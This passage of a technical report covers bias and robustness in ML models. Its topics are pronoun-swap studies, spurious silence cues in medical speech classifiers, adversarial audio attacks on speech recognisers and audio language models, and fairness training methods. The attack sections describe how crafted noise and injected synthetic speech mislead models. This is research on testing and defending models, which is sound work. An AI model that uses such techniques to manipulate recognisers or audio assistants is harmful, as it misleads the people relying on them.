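The accuracy gap between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that went against it narrowed in all four cases. The smaller model started with the larger gap and improved more. Biderman and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2023 by swapping pronouns late in the training of another family of models.

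This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between a model's answers and word counts, because the researchers changed the text and kept the rest of the training the same. As Nadkarni and colleagues note, it doesn't establish that pronouns near the names of professions are the only cause. Some of the bias may come from earlier text, which they didn't change.

The edit also made one gender's pronouns more common in the training text overall. The paper reports no control run that swaps as many pronouns in documents about other subjects. Such a run would show how much of the effect depends on the professions, serving the same purpose as a paraphrase baseline in a swap test. The 7-billion-parameter results come from only 18 and 29 sentence pairs, and both experiments cover a short, early stretch of training. Later training, including reinforcement learning, could strengthen or weaken what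 the model had learned by then.

### Stereotypes and facts in the same neurons

A model can't discard everything it has learned about gender, because it needs to know that "my sister" is "she". That follows from the meaning of "sister". "The nurse" is often "she" in English text too, but only because of who does the job and how people write about it. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) tested whether a model handles these two kinds of association separately.

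Researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B with prompts about people whose gender follows from a word's meaning and people whose gender is only suggested by a stereotype. For each kind of prompt, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections inside the model that reproduces at least 80% of its behaviour. The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama, the circuit that predicted gender from stereotypes could also fully reproduce the model's behaviour in predicting gender from pronouns.

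They then identified the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped predictions and switched them off by setting their output to zero. The table gives the average probability of each answer in Llama before and after they switched off 50 neurons.

| Answer | Stereotype prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gender | 67.7% → 47.0% | 91.5% → 79.9% |
| Other gender | 28.9% → 23.8% | 7.2% → 12.4% |
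| Neutral, such as "they" | 3.4% → 29.2% | 1.3% → 7.8% |

On the stereotype prompts, the change looks like an improvement, since most of the lost probability went to neutral answers. But the model also got worse at word meanings: it had preferred the right gender on every factual prompt, and after the change it preferred the wrong one on 5.5% of them. Veloso and Schütze warn that a benchmark containing only stereotypes would count the change as a success and not detect these errors.

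Measured in log-odds, the factual associations weakened at least as much as the stereotyped ones. The average probability of the expected answer fell by 1.00 on factual prompts and 0.86 on stereotype prompts. In percentage points, the factual prompts lost less (about 12, compared with 21) because they started further from an even split, like the clear review in the toy classifier. The smaller loss is therefore not good evidence that the two kinds of association are partly separate. The log-odds of an average are only a rough guide to individual prompts, but they give no sign that the factual answers were protected.

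The overlap probably arises because the model learns from text in which "sister" and "nurse" both appear with "she" in similar sentences, and nothing in those sentences shows that the link is part of the meaning of "sister" but only a custom for "nurse". The experiment covers only English and two fairly small models, so larger models may better separate definitions from customs.

### Diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from silence

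The clearest cases of misleading cues in audio come from medical research. Alzheimer's disease affects how people speak, and researchers have trained programs to detect it from recordings. Many of these researchers have used the Pitt corpus, in which patients and healthy volunteers describe a drawing of a kitchen scene.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, trained the speech model wav2vec 2.0 on these recordings and got a suspiciously good result. They then trained it on only the silent parts, joined together. For comparison, they used Mandarin recordings of people doing the same task at a hospital in Shanghai. The table shows how often the model correctly distinguished patients from volunteers.

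| Audio used | Pitt corpus, original | Pitt corpus, cleaned | Mandarin, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Participant's speech only | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Silence only | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% |

The model was right 98.9% of the time when the input contained no speech. The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unconscious movements.

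The cue seems to have been background noise or differences in volume. After Liu and colleagues reduced steady background noise and evened out the volume, accuracy on silence dropped to 63.1%. Patients made up about 63% of the sample, so a program that always answered "Alzheimer's" would have done about as well. The same cleaning barely affected accuracy on the Mandarin recordings, so it doesn't seem to remove useful speech.

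In another test, Liu and colleagues trained the model on participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It identified the participant's condition 83.1% of the time in the Pitt corpus and 64.1% in the Mandarin recordings. Interviewers might prompt confused patients more often, which could explain some of the accuracy in both sets of recordings. The much higher figure for Pitt suggests that patients' recordings shared a background that was also audible behind the interviewer.

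The cue must be mainly in the background noise or volume, rather than in the length of the pauses. Long pauses are a symptom of Alzheimer's disease, but Liu and colleagues joined the silent parts together without information about how long each one was, and cleaning the sound would not have changed the pauses. They don't establish how the cue arose. Differences in rooms, equipment or dates between the two groups would each be enough to produce it.

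Earlier results on this corpus may be inflated for the same reason. One program reached 94.2% accuracy on the original recordings, while four others that used only the audio from cleaned versions reached 72.9% to 79.2%.

### Does silence predict other diagnoses?

In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) repeated the silence test on five other collections of medical speech. They used several ways of turning sound into numbers, and the table shows the F1 scores for one of them, wav2vec 2.0. An F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

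| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Whole recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease, in Spanish | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease, in English | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that silence often works as well as the full recording. This is true for three of the five collections in this table. Speech helps in the two Parkinson's collections, and in one of them, MDVR-KCL, silence seems to be nearly useless.

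The equal scores for depression are less worrying than they look, because neither version has learned much. Both scored 0.74, while a classifier that always predicted "not depressed" would score about 0.66, since about three quarters of the participants weren't depressed. TORGO has only 15 speakers, with about three in the test set, so one unusual voice or microphone could change the result a lot. The software that detected silence also used a strict threshold for speech, so it could have classified some of a patient's faint or slurred words as silence.

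UCLASS gives the best evidence about recording conditions. Everyone in it stutters, so the researchers used the classifier to identify where each recording was made, and it could do this from silence alone. If another study recorded its patients in a clinic and its healthy volunteers at a university, a classifier could use the same information to guess the diagnosis.

On TORGO, one classifier relied most on measures of loudness, which depend on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. After the researchers gave all the recordings the same average volume, the classifier scored 0.83, compared with 0.82 on full recordings before the change. It then relied mainly on other features, including how much a resonance of the voice varied. Loudness had been a convenient cue but not a necessary one, much as the BERT models could reach the same accuracy with more or less reliance on gender.

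### A misleading cue or a missing skill?

When a model fails in noise but the words are still recoverable, it may have learned to treat the background as evidence, as in the Pitt corpus, or it may never have learned to pick out a voice from other sounds. If it treats the background as evidence, it should give confident answers to the background alone, and those answers should match whatever that background accompanied in training. If it can't pick out the voice, it should make more errors as the noise gets louder, even if the noise was never linked to particular words or labels.

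The Pitt corpus provides clear evidence that models use misleading cues, because its silences contain no speech to extract. So do the European Parliament recordings, whose sound led speech recognisers to reproduce mistakes in the official transcripts. In both cases, though, the cue raised the test score, so the results point to likely failures on other recordings rather than observed failures in noise.

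When used as a speech recogniser, wav2vec 2.0 made far more errors in noise than people or Parakeet did on the same recordings. A missing skill better explains these errors than a learned link between noise and particular words, because the model's training audiobooks were mostly quiet and gave it little opportunity to learn such a link. But wav2vec 2.0 and Parakeet also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't prove that a lack of noisy speech in training caused the errors. A direct test would be to train two copies of one recogniser on the same recordings, with random noise added for only one of them.

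Sometimes both explanations apply. The older recogniser that labelled most consonants "s" in white noise had probably learned that a hiss means "s", which works in a quiet room. It also couldn't separate the hiss of the noise from the hiss of the speech.

Whisper tends to write "thanks for watching" over silence, apparently because of a misleading cue in captions at the ends of online videos. That would explain the choice of words, but a decoder that is bad at stopping could explain why it writes anything at all. Settling this would require retraining Whisper without those captions, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with pronouns, but OpenAI hasn't published the training recordings.

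The cause is even less clear for Phi-4-multimodal, which answered written science questions less accurately when a faint hiss was played with them. Because the questions were in text, an inability to extract speech from noise can't explain the drop. The hiss could have acted as a misleading cue only if training had linked hiss to particular answers, which the experiment didn't test.

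## How do ordinary edits differ from adversarial attacks?

In nearly all the tests described so far, researchers chose the edit before running the model. They swapped "he" for "she", or added café noise at 10 dB, without knowing which change would do the most harm. In an adversarial attack, a program tries many changes to an input, checks how the model responds, and keeps the most damaging one.

A fixed edit measures average behaviour, while a search looks for the worst case:

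average-case error rate = P(the model is wrong after a randomly drawn edit)

worst-case error rate = P(the model is wrong after at least one allowed edit)

Random edits can cause errors far less often than adversarial attacks do. Suppose a hotel review has five words that each have three near-synonyms. That gives four options per word, so the review has 4⁵ = 1,024 versions. If a sentiment model classifies 1,020 of them correctly, a random rewording causes an error 0.4% of the time, but a program that tries every version always finds an error. For a pronoun swap alone, there is usually only one alternative to try, so the gap disappears.

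Researchers sometimes call an edit "adversarial" even when nobody searched for one that would make the model fail. *AnchorPrompt* (2026), a paper on making audio language models more reliable, tests them with white noise and with "adversarial audio injection", in which a synthetic voice speaks a wrong answer during the recording. The injection is hostile, but it is the same for every model, so it measures average behaviour, as the white noise does.

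### Early attacks on text and speech

Word-substitution attacks on text classifiers date from the late 2010s. An attack program starts with a text that the classifier labels correctly and replaces words with near-synonyms. It keeps the replacements that lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and stops when the classifier's label changes. A person then has to check that the text still means the same thing, since a poor synonym can change which label is correct.

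An attacker has many more options with a sound wave than with text, because they can change every sample slightly. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser. They had full access to the model, so they could calculate how a small change to each sample would affect the probability of a phrase they had chosen. Their program made thousands of small adjustments while keeping the added sound quiet.

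One adversarial attack on a speech recogniser was tested on 100 recordings, with ten false transcripts chosen for each. It produced the exact chosen transcript every time. On average, the peak of the added sound was 31 dB below the peak of the recording, or about 1/35 of its amplitude. Making the recogniser output nothing required even quieter sound, below −45 dB, while making it transcribe classical music as speech required louder sound, at about −20 dB.

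These adversarial examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker. Adding a little random noise, too faint to affect the transcript of an ordinary recording, also stopped them from working. Carlini and Wagner could make examples that still worked with such noise, but the adversarial sound added to the recording had to be about 10 dB louder.

Other researchers soon removed some of these limits. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a speech classifier without knowing its internal workings and succeeded 87% of the time. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) hid the added sound beneath louder parts of the recording, where listeners couldn't detect it. They also made examples that still worked under simulated room acoustics.

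### Crafted and random noise in recent tests

In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) compared random and crafted noise at the same signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), 20 dB, where speech has 100 times the power of the noise. They added noise to a three-second stretch of audiobook recordings and measured the word error rate (WER) of wav2vec 2.0. The table shows the setting where their own attack worked best.

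| Noise added at 20 dB | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| White noise | within about 0.2 points of the clean rate |
| One crafted sound used on every recording | 17.4% |
| Search using the whole recording | 17.0% |
| Noise generated from the preceding second of speech and a language model's guess at the next words | 35.6% |

Judged by the white noise result alone, wav2vec 2.0 looks almost unaffected at this level. The result in the last row is twice as bad as the result from the search that used the whole recording, even though that search had more information about the speech. The whole-recording search must therefore have missed noise that was within its limits and much more harmful than the noise it found. An attack's success rate is only a lower limit on the worst case, because a better search may succeed more often.

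The same crafted noise also raised the WER of HuBERT, a similar recogniser, to as much as 19%. Whisper small's WER stayed within about 1.5 points of its rate on clean audio. But the researchers had designed the noise for other models, so this doesn't show how much noise designed for Whisper would raise its WER.

The gap was smaller in a test of Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model from 2024. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) had the model transcribe 2,000 short clips with random or crafted noise of similar size. They counted an output as disrupted if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of its outputs on clean audio, so about 1% would count as disrupted without added noise. At the quieter of two noise levels, random noise disrupted 5.65% of outputs and crafted noise disrupted 15.45%.

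Neither experiment used one of the strongest systems of 2026. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats resistance to everyday noise and resistance to deliberate attack as separate properties, and concludes that research on attacks is well ahead of research on defences.

### Features that predict well but change easily

Attacks work partly because the patterns that training rewards include some too faint for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make this argument for image classifiers. They define a feature f as any calculation that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature useful if it tends to agree with the label:

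average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each input:

average of [the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) over all allowed δ] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist by slightly altering each picture in a training set so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class. They then labelled the picture with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", although it still looked like a dog to a person. A new classifier trained only on these pictures did well on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. The faint changes must therefore have contained information that a classifier can use to recognise real cats.

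On this view, a model can be fragile even when it has learned accurate patterns from its data. The faint pattern predicts "cat" in ordinary pictures, and training doesn't discourage the model from using it unless that training includes attacks. This also explains why one attack can work on several models, since models trained on similar data are likely to learn similar patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these exceptions "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one trained model that don't correspond to any useful feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful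 in general, and argues that if they were, a model should be able to learn good image representations from them alone.

### Is a pronoun a non-robust feature?

Elsewhere in this report, a non-robust cue is one that misleads a model once its usual link to the answer breaks. Ilyas and colleagues instead call a feature non-robust if a small change to the input can reverse it. The surgical ink in the skin cancer photographs is non-robust in the first sense, but it may be quite robust in the second, because a tiny change to each pixel can't erase a thick pen mark.

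A pronoun can be made to fit the technical definition. For the toy hotel classifier, we can restrict the data to reviews with one of the two pronouns and define f(x) as +1 for "she" and −1 for "he". The pronoun agrees with the label y in 60% of these reviews, so the average of y × f(x) is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the feature is useful. An attacker who may swap pronouns can always make the pronoun disagree with the label, which lowers the average to −1.

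The theory still fits pronoun swaps poorly. It was meant to explain changes that people don't notice, but any reader can see that "he" has become "she". An attacker also can't change a pronoun slightly, as they can a sound wave, because no intermediate steps exist between the two words. And a simple imbalance in the reviews is enough to explain why the model uses the pronoun, so the theory isn't needed for that.

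### From random noise to a nearby error

Crafted noise can be much smaller than random noise and still cause an error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, show how the two are linked, starting with a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each sample of a recording by a weight, adds the results, and chooses a label based on whether the sum is above or below a threshold. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, the gap between the sum and the threshold equals the distance d from the recording to the decision boundary, where the label changes.

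Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every sample. The variance of the resulting change in the sum is

s² × (w₁² + w₂² + …) = s²

so the sum also changes by a random amount with standard deviation s, however many samples there are. The label changes when the noise pushes the sum across the threshold. A Gaussian variable goes more than 2.33 standard deviations in a given direction 1% of the time, so if the noise causes 1% errors, the boundary is 2.33s away.

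The noise is much longer than the distance to the boundary. Its length, the square root of the sum of its squared values, is typically about s√n for n samples. One second of audio often has 16,000 samples, which makes the length about 126 times s. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary needs a change only 2.33 times s long, about 54 times shorter. Random noise has to be longer because it is spread over 16,000 directions, and only one of them affects the label.

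A factor of 54 is about 35 dB. If random noise at an SNR of 0 dB causes a 1% error rate, a crafted change at an SNR of about 35 dB is enough to cause an error.

Reducing the error rate under noise from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the distance to the boundary, to 4.75s. The attacker's change can still be about 27 times smaller than the noise.

### Where the argument stops holding

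The image classifiers that Ford and colleagues tested mostly came close to the formula's prediction, even though neural networks aren't linear. For one picture, the formula predicted that the nearest error would be at a distance of 0.081, and a search found one at 0.159. For another, the predicted distance was 0.246, and the search found an error at 0.189.

Part of the argument applies to any classifier. Ford and colleagues use a theorem about Gaussian distributions to show that if a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of an input wrong, at least half of those copies lie within 2.33 noise standard deviations of an error. This result covers only the noisy copies. For a clean recording, the distance to the nearest error depends on the shape of the decision boundary, and a curved boundary can be further away.

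A model can resist adversarial attacks but still handle random noise poorly. One classifier of handwritten digits, trained on adversarial attacks, resisted small changes well. But with Gaussian noise added, it was right only 78.2% of the time, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained model. When random pixels were blacked out, it was right 27.5% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary model.

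*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) also finds that ordinary and adversarial errors differ. On an artificial image task with a known true boundary between classes, ordinary errors were mostly on difficult cases near that boundary, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, including on easy cases.

The linear approximation also has limits for speech recognition. Carlini and Wagner found that one step in the direction it suggested could cause a transcription error but could not produce a chosen phrase. For that, they needed many small steps, with a new calculation after each. The formula predicts only the smallest change that causes any error, so it may underestimate how much an attacker has to change the audio to get a particular sentence.

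The formula also assumes that the noise on each sample is independent. Café noise doesn't fit this assumption, because neighbouring samples are related and some of the sound is speech. At high noise levels, some errors occur because the words are no longer recoverable, and these errors are weak evidence of how the recogniser handles a clear recording.

### What can each test certify?

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested recognisers on both everyday noise and attacks. The table shows the rise in WER in percentage points. The noise figures are adjusted for how badly each type of noise degrades the sound, so figures can be compared only within a column.

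| Recogniser | Everyday noise (adjusted) | Attack designed for each recording | One attack for all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.1 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 4.2 | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Canary-1B | 4.4 | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| Whisper base | 8.7 | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 19.0 | 31.1 | 16.6 |

Of these five, wav2vec 2.0 did worst in everyday noise but best against attacks designed for each recording, though it still made 31 more errors per hundred words under attack. Parakeet did well in noise and much worse under attack. Resistance to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee resistance to another, since Whisper base had the worst result in one attack column and the best in the other.

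A speech model's accuracy in a noisy room is weak evidence of how it will handle an adversary who can search for weaknesses, and a model that resists attacks may still transcribe noisy speech badly. The same applies to pronoun swaps. If a model gives the same answer before and after the swap on 3,000 randomly chosen texts, its flip rate on similar texts is probably below 0.1%. That is useful evidence about how the model responds to gender, but an attacker who can reword the rest of the text has many other edits to try.

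A successful adversarial attack proves that a harmful edit exists, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that had seemed to protect image classifiers. The defences had only blocked the information that the search used to find errors, and none of them improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. Testing on ordinary noise requires no search and would have given an early warning of the problem.

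## What makes models less sensitive, and at what cost?

Developers can remove the irrelevant part of an input before it reaches the model, or train the model to ignore it. Removing it can also remove something the model needs. Training mostly protects against edits similar to those the model was trained on.

### Three methods for text classifiers

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) compared three methods for reducing sensitivity in a classifier that scores how likely an online comment is to be toxic. Without these methods, the classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. The word "gay" occurs relatively often in toxic comments, so the classifier had learned to treat it as a sign of toxicity, though an unreliable one.

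These two sentences are x and x′. The correct label y is "not toxic" for both. f(x) is the classifier's probability of "toxic", and J(f(x), y) is the ordinary training loss, which is small when the probability fits the label.

The simplest method hides identity words. It replaces every word on a list with the same placeholder, so both sentences become "Some people are IDENTITY" and must get the same score:

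f(hide(x)) = f(hide(x′))

Counterfactual data augmentation adds swapped copies of the training texts and gives each copy the label of its original:

loss = J(f(x), y) + J(f(x′), y)

In the toy hotel classifier, adding a copy of every review with the pronouns swapped puts each pronoun in 5% of positive reviews and 5% of negative reviews, so its weight becomes ln(0.05 / 0.05) = 0.

Counterfactual logit pairing adds a penalty for any difference within a pair. It uses the log-odds of "toxic", written g(x) and also called the logit:

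loss = J(f(x), y) + λ × |g(x) − g(x′)|

The log-odds for 98% and 2% are +3.89 and −3.89, so this pair adds a penalty of 7.78λ. The developer chooses λ to set how much equal scores matter compared with correct ones. The table shows each method's effect on the example and two similar sentences.

| Some people are … | Ordinary training | Hiding | Swapped copies | Logit pairing, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
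| gay | 98% | 61% | 82% | 14% |
| straight | 2% | 61% | 11% | 14% |
| Muslim | 46% | 61% | 24% | 14% |
| Christian (not used in training) | 4% | 16% | 2% | 14% |

Hiding made the first two scores equal, but at a 50% threshold it labeled both sentences toxic. Because "Christian" wasn't on the list, hiding didn't close the gap between "Muslim" and "Christian", which went from 42 points to 45. Logit pairing gave all four sentences the same low score.

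### Did the methods work for other identity words?

Garg and colleagues used 35 identity words in training and held out others for testing. They swapped identity words in short, non-toxic comments from another forum and measured the average absolute change in score.

| Method | Words used in training | Words kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Hiding | 0.000 | 0.090 |
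| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Garg and colleagues conclude that logit pairing generalises better than hiding, but the advantage is small. With λ = 5, the shift fell by 99% for words used in training but by only about a sixth for other words.

Swapped copies did surprisingly little even for the training words. One possible reason is that a comment about gay people can be swapped in 34 ways. Unless the training set includes most of these versions, the copies can't fully offset the link between "gay" and toxicity in the original comments. A pronoun has only one obvious counterpart, so augmentation should work better for pronouns, as it does in the toy classifier.

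### What the classifier stopped catching

Overall accuracy barely changed. Garg and colleagues measured it with the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. The AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method.

The drawback appears only in comments that mention an identity group. Among the toxic ones, the classifier trained with logit pairing (λ = 5) missed 83 that the ordinary classifier caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary classifier missed. For 27 of the 83, one of the researchers judged that swapping the identity word could change the correct label. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but it stops being one if "gay" is replaced with "straight". A classifier that treats both versions alike will miss such insults, but this doesn't explain the other 56 misses.

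Garg and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments. It didn't help, because the penalty still pushed the classifier's internal representations of the identity words close together, so the classifier treated them alike in insults too.

Hiding also works with language models and requires no retraining. In the *EQUITRIAGE* audit, it removed nearly all of Gemini's flips. But a triage nurse needs to know the patient's age, and sometimes their gender.

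### Why two good answers need not match

A chatbot answers in paragraphs, so its output has no single score to equalise. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to train for equal treatment in open-ended answers in their Meta paper, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*.

Requiring identical text would be too strict. If one prompt is about a woman and the other about a man, "She can call her doctor tomorrow" and "He can call his doctor tomorrow" are equally good advice, but swapping them would give each patient the wrong pronouns.

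Demir and colleagues still tried a version of exact matching that penalises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts, given the same preceding text. It did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests but poorly on open-ended answers. The two answers in a pair tended to start alike and then diverge, because a short remark about the person's identity was enough to change what followed. When a white user and a Black user asked how to reach a savings goal, the model told only the Black user about workshops at Black-led banks and churches.

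### Why rewards from two prompts can't be compared

The alternative is to compare how good the answers are. In reinforcement learning, a chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model itself learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt:

loss = −ln σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

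Here r is the reward and σ converts log-odds into a probability. Adding 3 points to every reward under prompt x leaves the difference, and therefore the loss, unchanged. This training doesn't put rewards for different prompts on the same scale, so an average reward of 8 for answers about a man and 5 for answers about a woman doesn't mean that the man got better answers.

Demir and colleagues used their reward model to score identical answers under both versions of a prompt. The answer got a higher reward under the male prompt in 73.8% of comparisons and under the white prompt in 69.0%. The average difference was about 0.24 points in both cases.

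That constant preference has no effect on training with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method they used, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. A smaller effect does influence training. With the constant preference removed, the reward model still scored an answer higher under the prompt it was written for, by about 0.15 points for gender and 0.09 for race. This bonus rewards the chatbot for tailoring its answers to the person's group, even when the question doesn't call for it.

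### Matching expected rewards

Their most successful method scores both sets of answers under the same prompt. A simple program swaps gendered or racial words in an answer, turning "he" into "she" while leaving phrases such as "White House" alone. If y is an answer to the female prompt x, and y′ an answer to the male prompt x′, training minimises:

½ × [mean r(x, y) − mean r(x, swap(y′))]² + ½ × [mean r(x′, y′) − mean r(x′, swap(y))]²

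Suppose the woman's answers have an average reward of 5 and the man's have an average of 8. When the man's answers are rewritten to refer to a woman and scored under her prompt, their average is 6. The gap in quality is then 1 point, and the other 2 points come from the difference in scale. Training pushes the average reward of the woman's answers up and that of the man's down.

The model could therefore close the gap by giving men worse answers, but the training objective still includes the ordinary reward for good answers, which discourages this. All the methods ended with similar rewards on prompts that mentioned no demographic group, so there was little sign of a general loss of quality.

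### Standard training widened the differences

Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in gender or in race (Black or white). A language model labelled the pairs using a policy the researchers developed with domain experts. In 1,737 pairs, both prompts should get the same answer, as with cooking instructions. In 379, the answers should differ, as with a request for notable female or male filmmakers. In the other 466, such as advice before a blind date, either approach is acceptable.

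They started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and first trained it on 10,000 prompts that didn't refer to people. The resulting model treated groups much alike but wasn't very helpful. Standard reinforcement learning then made it more helpful but widened the differences between groups. It had the largest gap between groups of any method on DiscrimEval, the set of yes-or-no decisions about people that Yang and colleagues also used. Three AI judges also gave it lower scores than before on all four aspects of equal treatment: the advice itself, the ability it assumed, its tone, and unprompted remarks about identity.

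Reward matching reduced these differences but did not prevent them from growing. The paper plots its results over training and gives scores out of 100 for a few examples, but it doesn't give an overall percentage reduction. One pair asked how to help a "white grandma" or a "black grandma" find a Medicare plan. After standard training, the answer about the Black grandmother called for "culturally competent" support and suggested searching for a "Black Medicare navigator". The pair scored 47, compared with 95 after reward matching. Two other pairs went from 61 to 92 and from 86 to 100. The researchers chose these examples, so the average improvement may be smaller.

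The judges' scores are also a fairly indirect measure, because each judge saw only one answer and had to imagine how it would change for the other group. Agreement between judges was only fair after correcting for chance. Averaging over many pairs reduces random errors, but not a bias that all three judges share.

The finding about standard training comes from one small model and one reward model, with an unusually neutral starting point. The mechanism could well apply more widely, since any reward model that gives tailored answers higher scores would encourage them. A developer could easily miss the effect, because standard training appeared to do no harm on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias.

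### Did the model still use gender when it mattered?

In another experiment, Demir and colleagues trained models on a mixture of prompts and applied reward matching only where both people should get the same answer. On pairs where the answers should differ, the judges' scores fell under standard training but stayed near their starting level with matching. The model trained with matching also used demographic information about as much as the standard one, so it had not learned to ignore gender and race.

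On the fixed-choice tests, however, the matched model got fewer questions right than the standard model when the correct answer required treating groups differently, and its DiscrimEval gap ended as large as the standard model's. With mixed training, which is closer to how a company would train a real chatbot, matching improved the wording and advice in open-ended answers but not the yes-or-no decisions.

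### Training on noisy or incomplete sound

Developers can't remove background noise from a recording as easily as a pronoun from text, because the noise overlaps with the words. But they can train a speech recogniser on noisy recordings.

Pranida and colleagues trained versions of Whisper on about 60 hours of read speech in each of two Indonesian languages, Sundanese and Javanese. They trained one version on clean recordings only and another on recordings mixed with sirens, traffic, chatter and other sounds at a range of signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs).

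A third version used SpecAugment, which blanks out random strips of a clean recording's spectrogram. If S(t, f) is the power at time t and frequency f, the model receives:

S(t, f) × M(t, f)

where M is 0 inside the strips and 1 elsewhere. Some strips remove a moment of sound and others remove a band of frequencies. The model has to work out the words from what remains, much as it must when noise covers a consonant. This requires no recordings of noise.

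The table shows word error rates (WERs) for the large-v3 model. The test used types of noise that were not in the model's training data.

| Language and SNR | Clean training | Masking | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundanese, no noise | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Sundanese, 10 dB | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Sundanese, 0 dB | 12.8% | 11.2% | 9.3% |
| Sundanese, −10 dB | 79.1% | 61.8% | 32.2% |
| Sundanese, −20 dB | 107.3% | 96.2% | 65.1% |
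| Javanese, no noise | 21.1% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| Javanese, 10 dB | 25.5% | 24.9% | 25.2% |
| Javanese, 0 dB | 41.0% | 38.1% | 35.2% |
| Javanese, −10 dB | 98.3% | 86.2% | 68.5% |
| Javanese, −20 dB | 119.1% | 108.1% | 219.1% |

Noise training worsened results by 0.4 points on clean Sundanese and 1.4 points on clean Javanese. It made almost no difference at 10 dB but helped a lot in louder noise. Masking did less harm on clean speech but also helped less in loud noise.

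Averaged over the four noisiest levels, from −20 to −5 dB, noise training cut the WER on Sundanese from 79.9% to 41.4%. On Javanese it raised the WER from 100.8% to 115.0%, which contradicts the paper's claim that noise training consistently beats clean training in loud noise. But the Javanese average is misleading, because noise training still helped at −10 and −5 dB. All of the harm came at −15 and −20 dB, where the noise has about 30 and 100 times the power of the speech. At −20 dB the model made more than two errors for every word spoken, so it must have added many words that nobody said.

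Smaller models can lose more accuracy on clean speech from the same training. Noise training raised the medium-sized Whisper's WER on clean Sundanese from 4.0% to 5.5%, although it also cut the average WER at the four noisiest levels from 199% to 56%.

### Learning from the clean version of the same recording

Developers can train audio language models on their answers to questions as well as on transcripts. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *EchoDistill*, use two copies of a model. The copy in training hears a noisy recording and writes several answers. A frozen copy hears the clean recording and gives its own probabilities for each next token of those same answers. The difference between the two copies, D, is the average of:

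KL(probabilities with clean audio, probabilities with noisy audio)

Training reduces D, so the model learns to respond to noisy audio as it would to clean audio. Training also rewards correct answers and adds a bonus proportional to e^(−D) when the two copies agree. Wrong answers get no bonus, so the model isn't rewarded for copying the frozen copy's mistakes.

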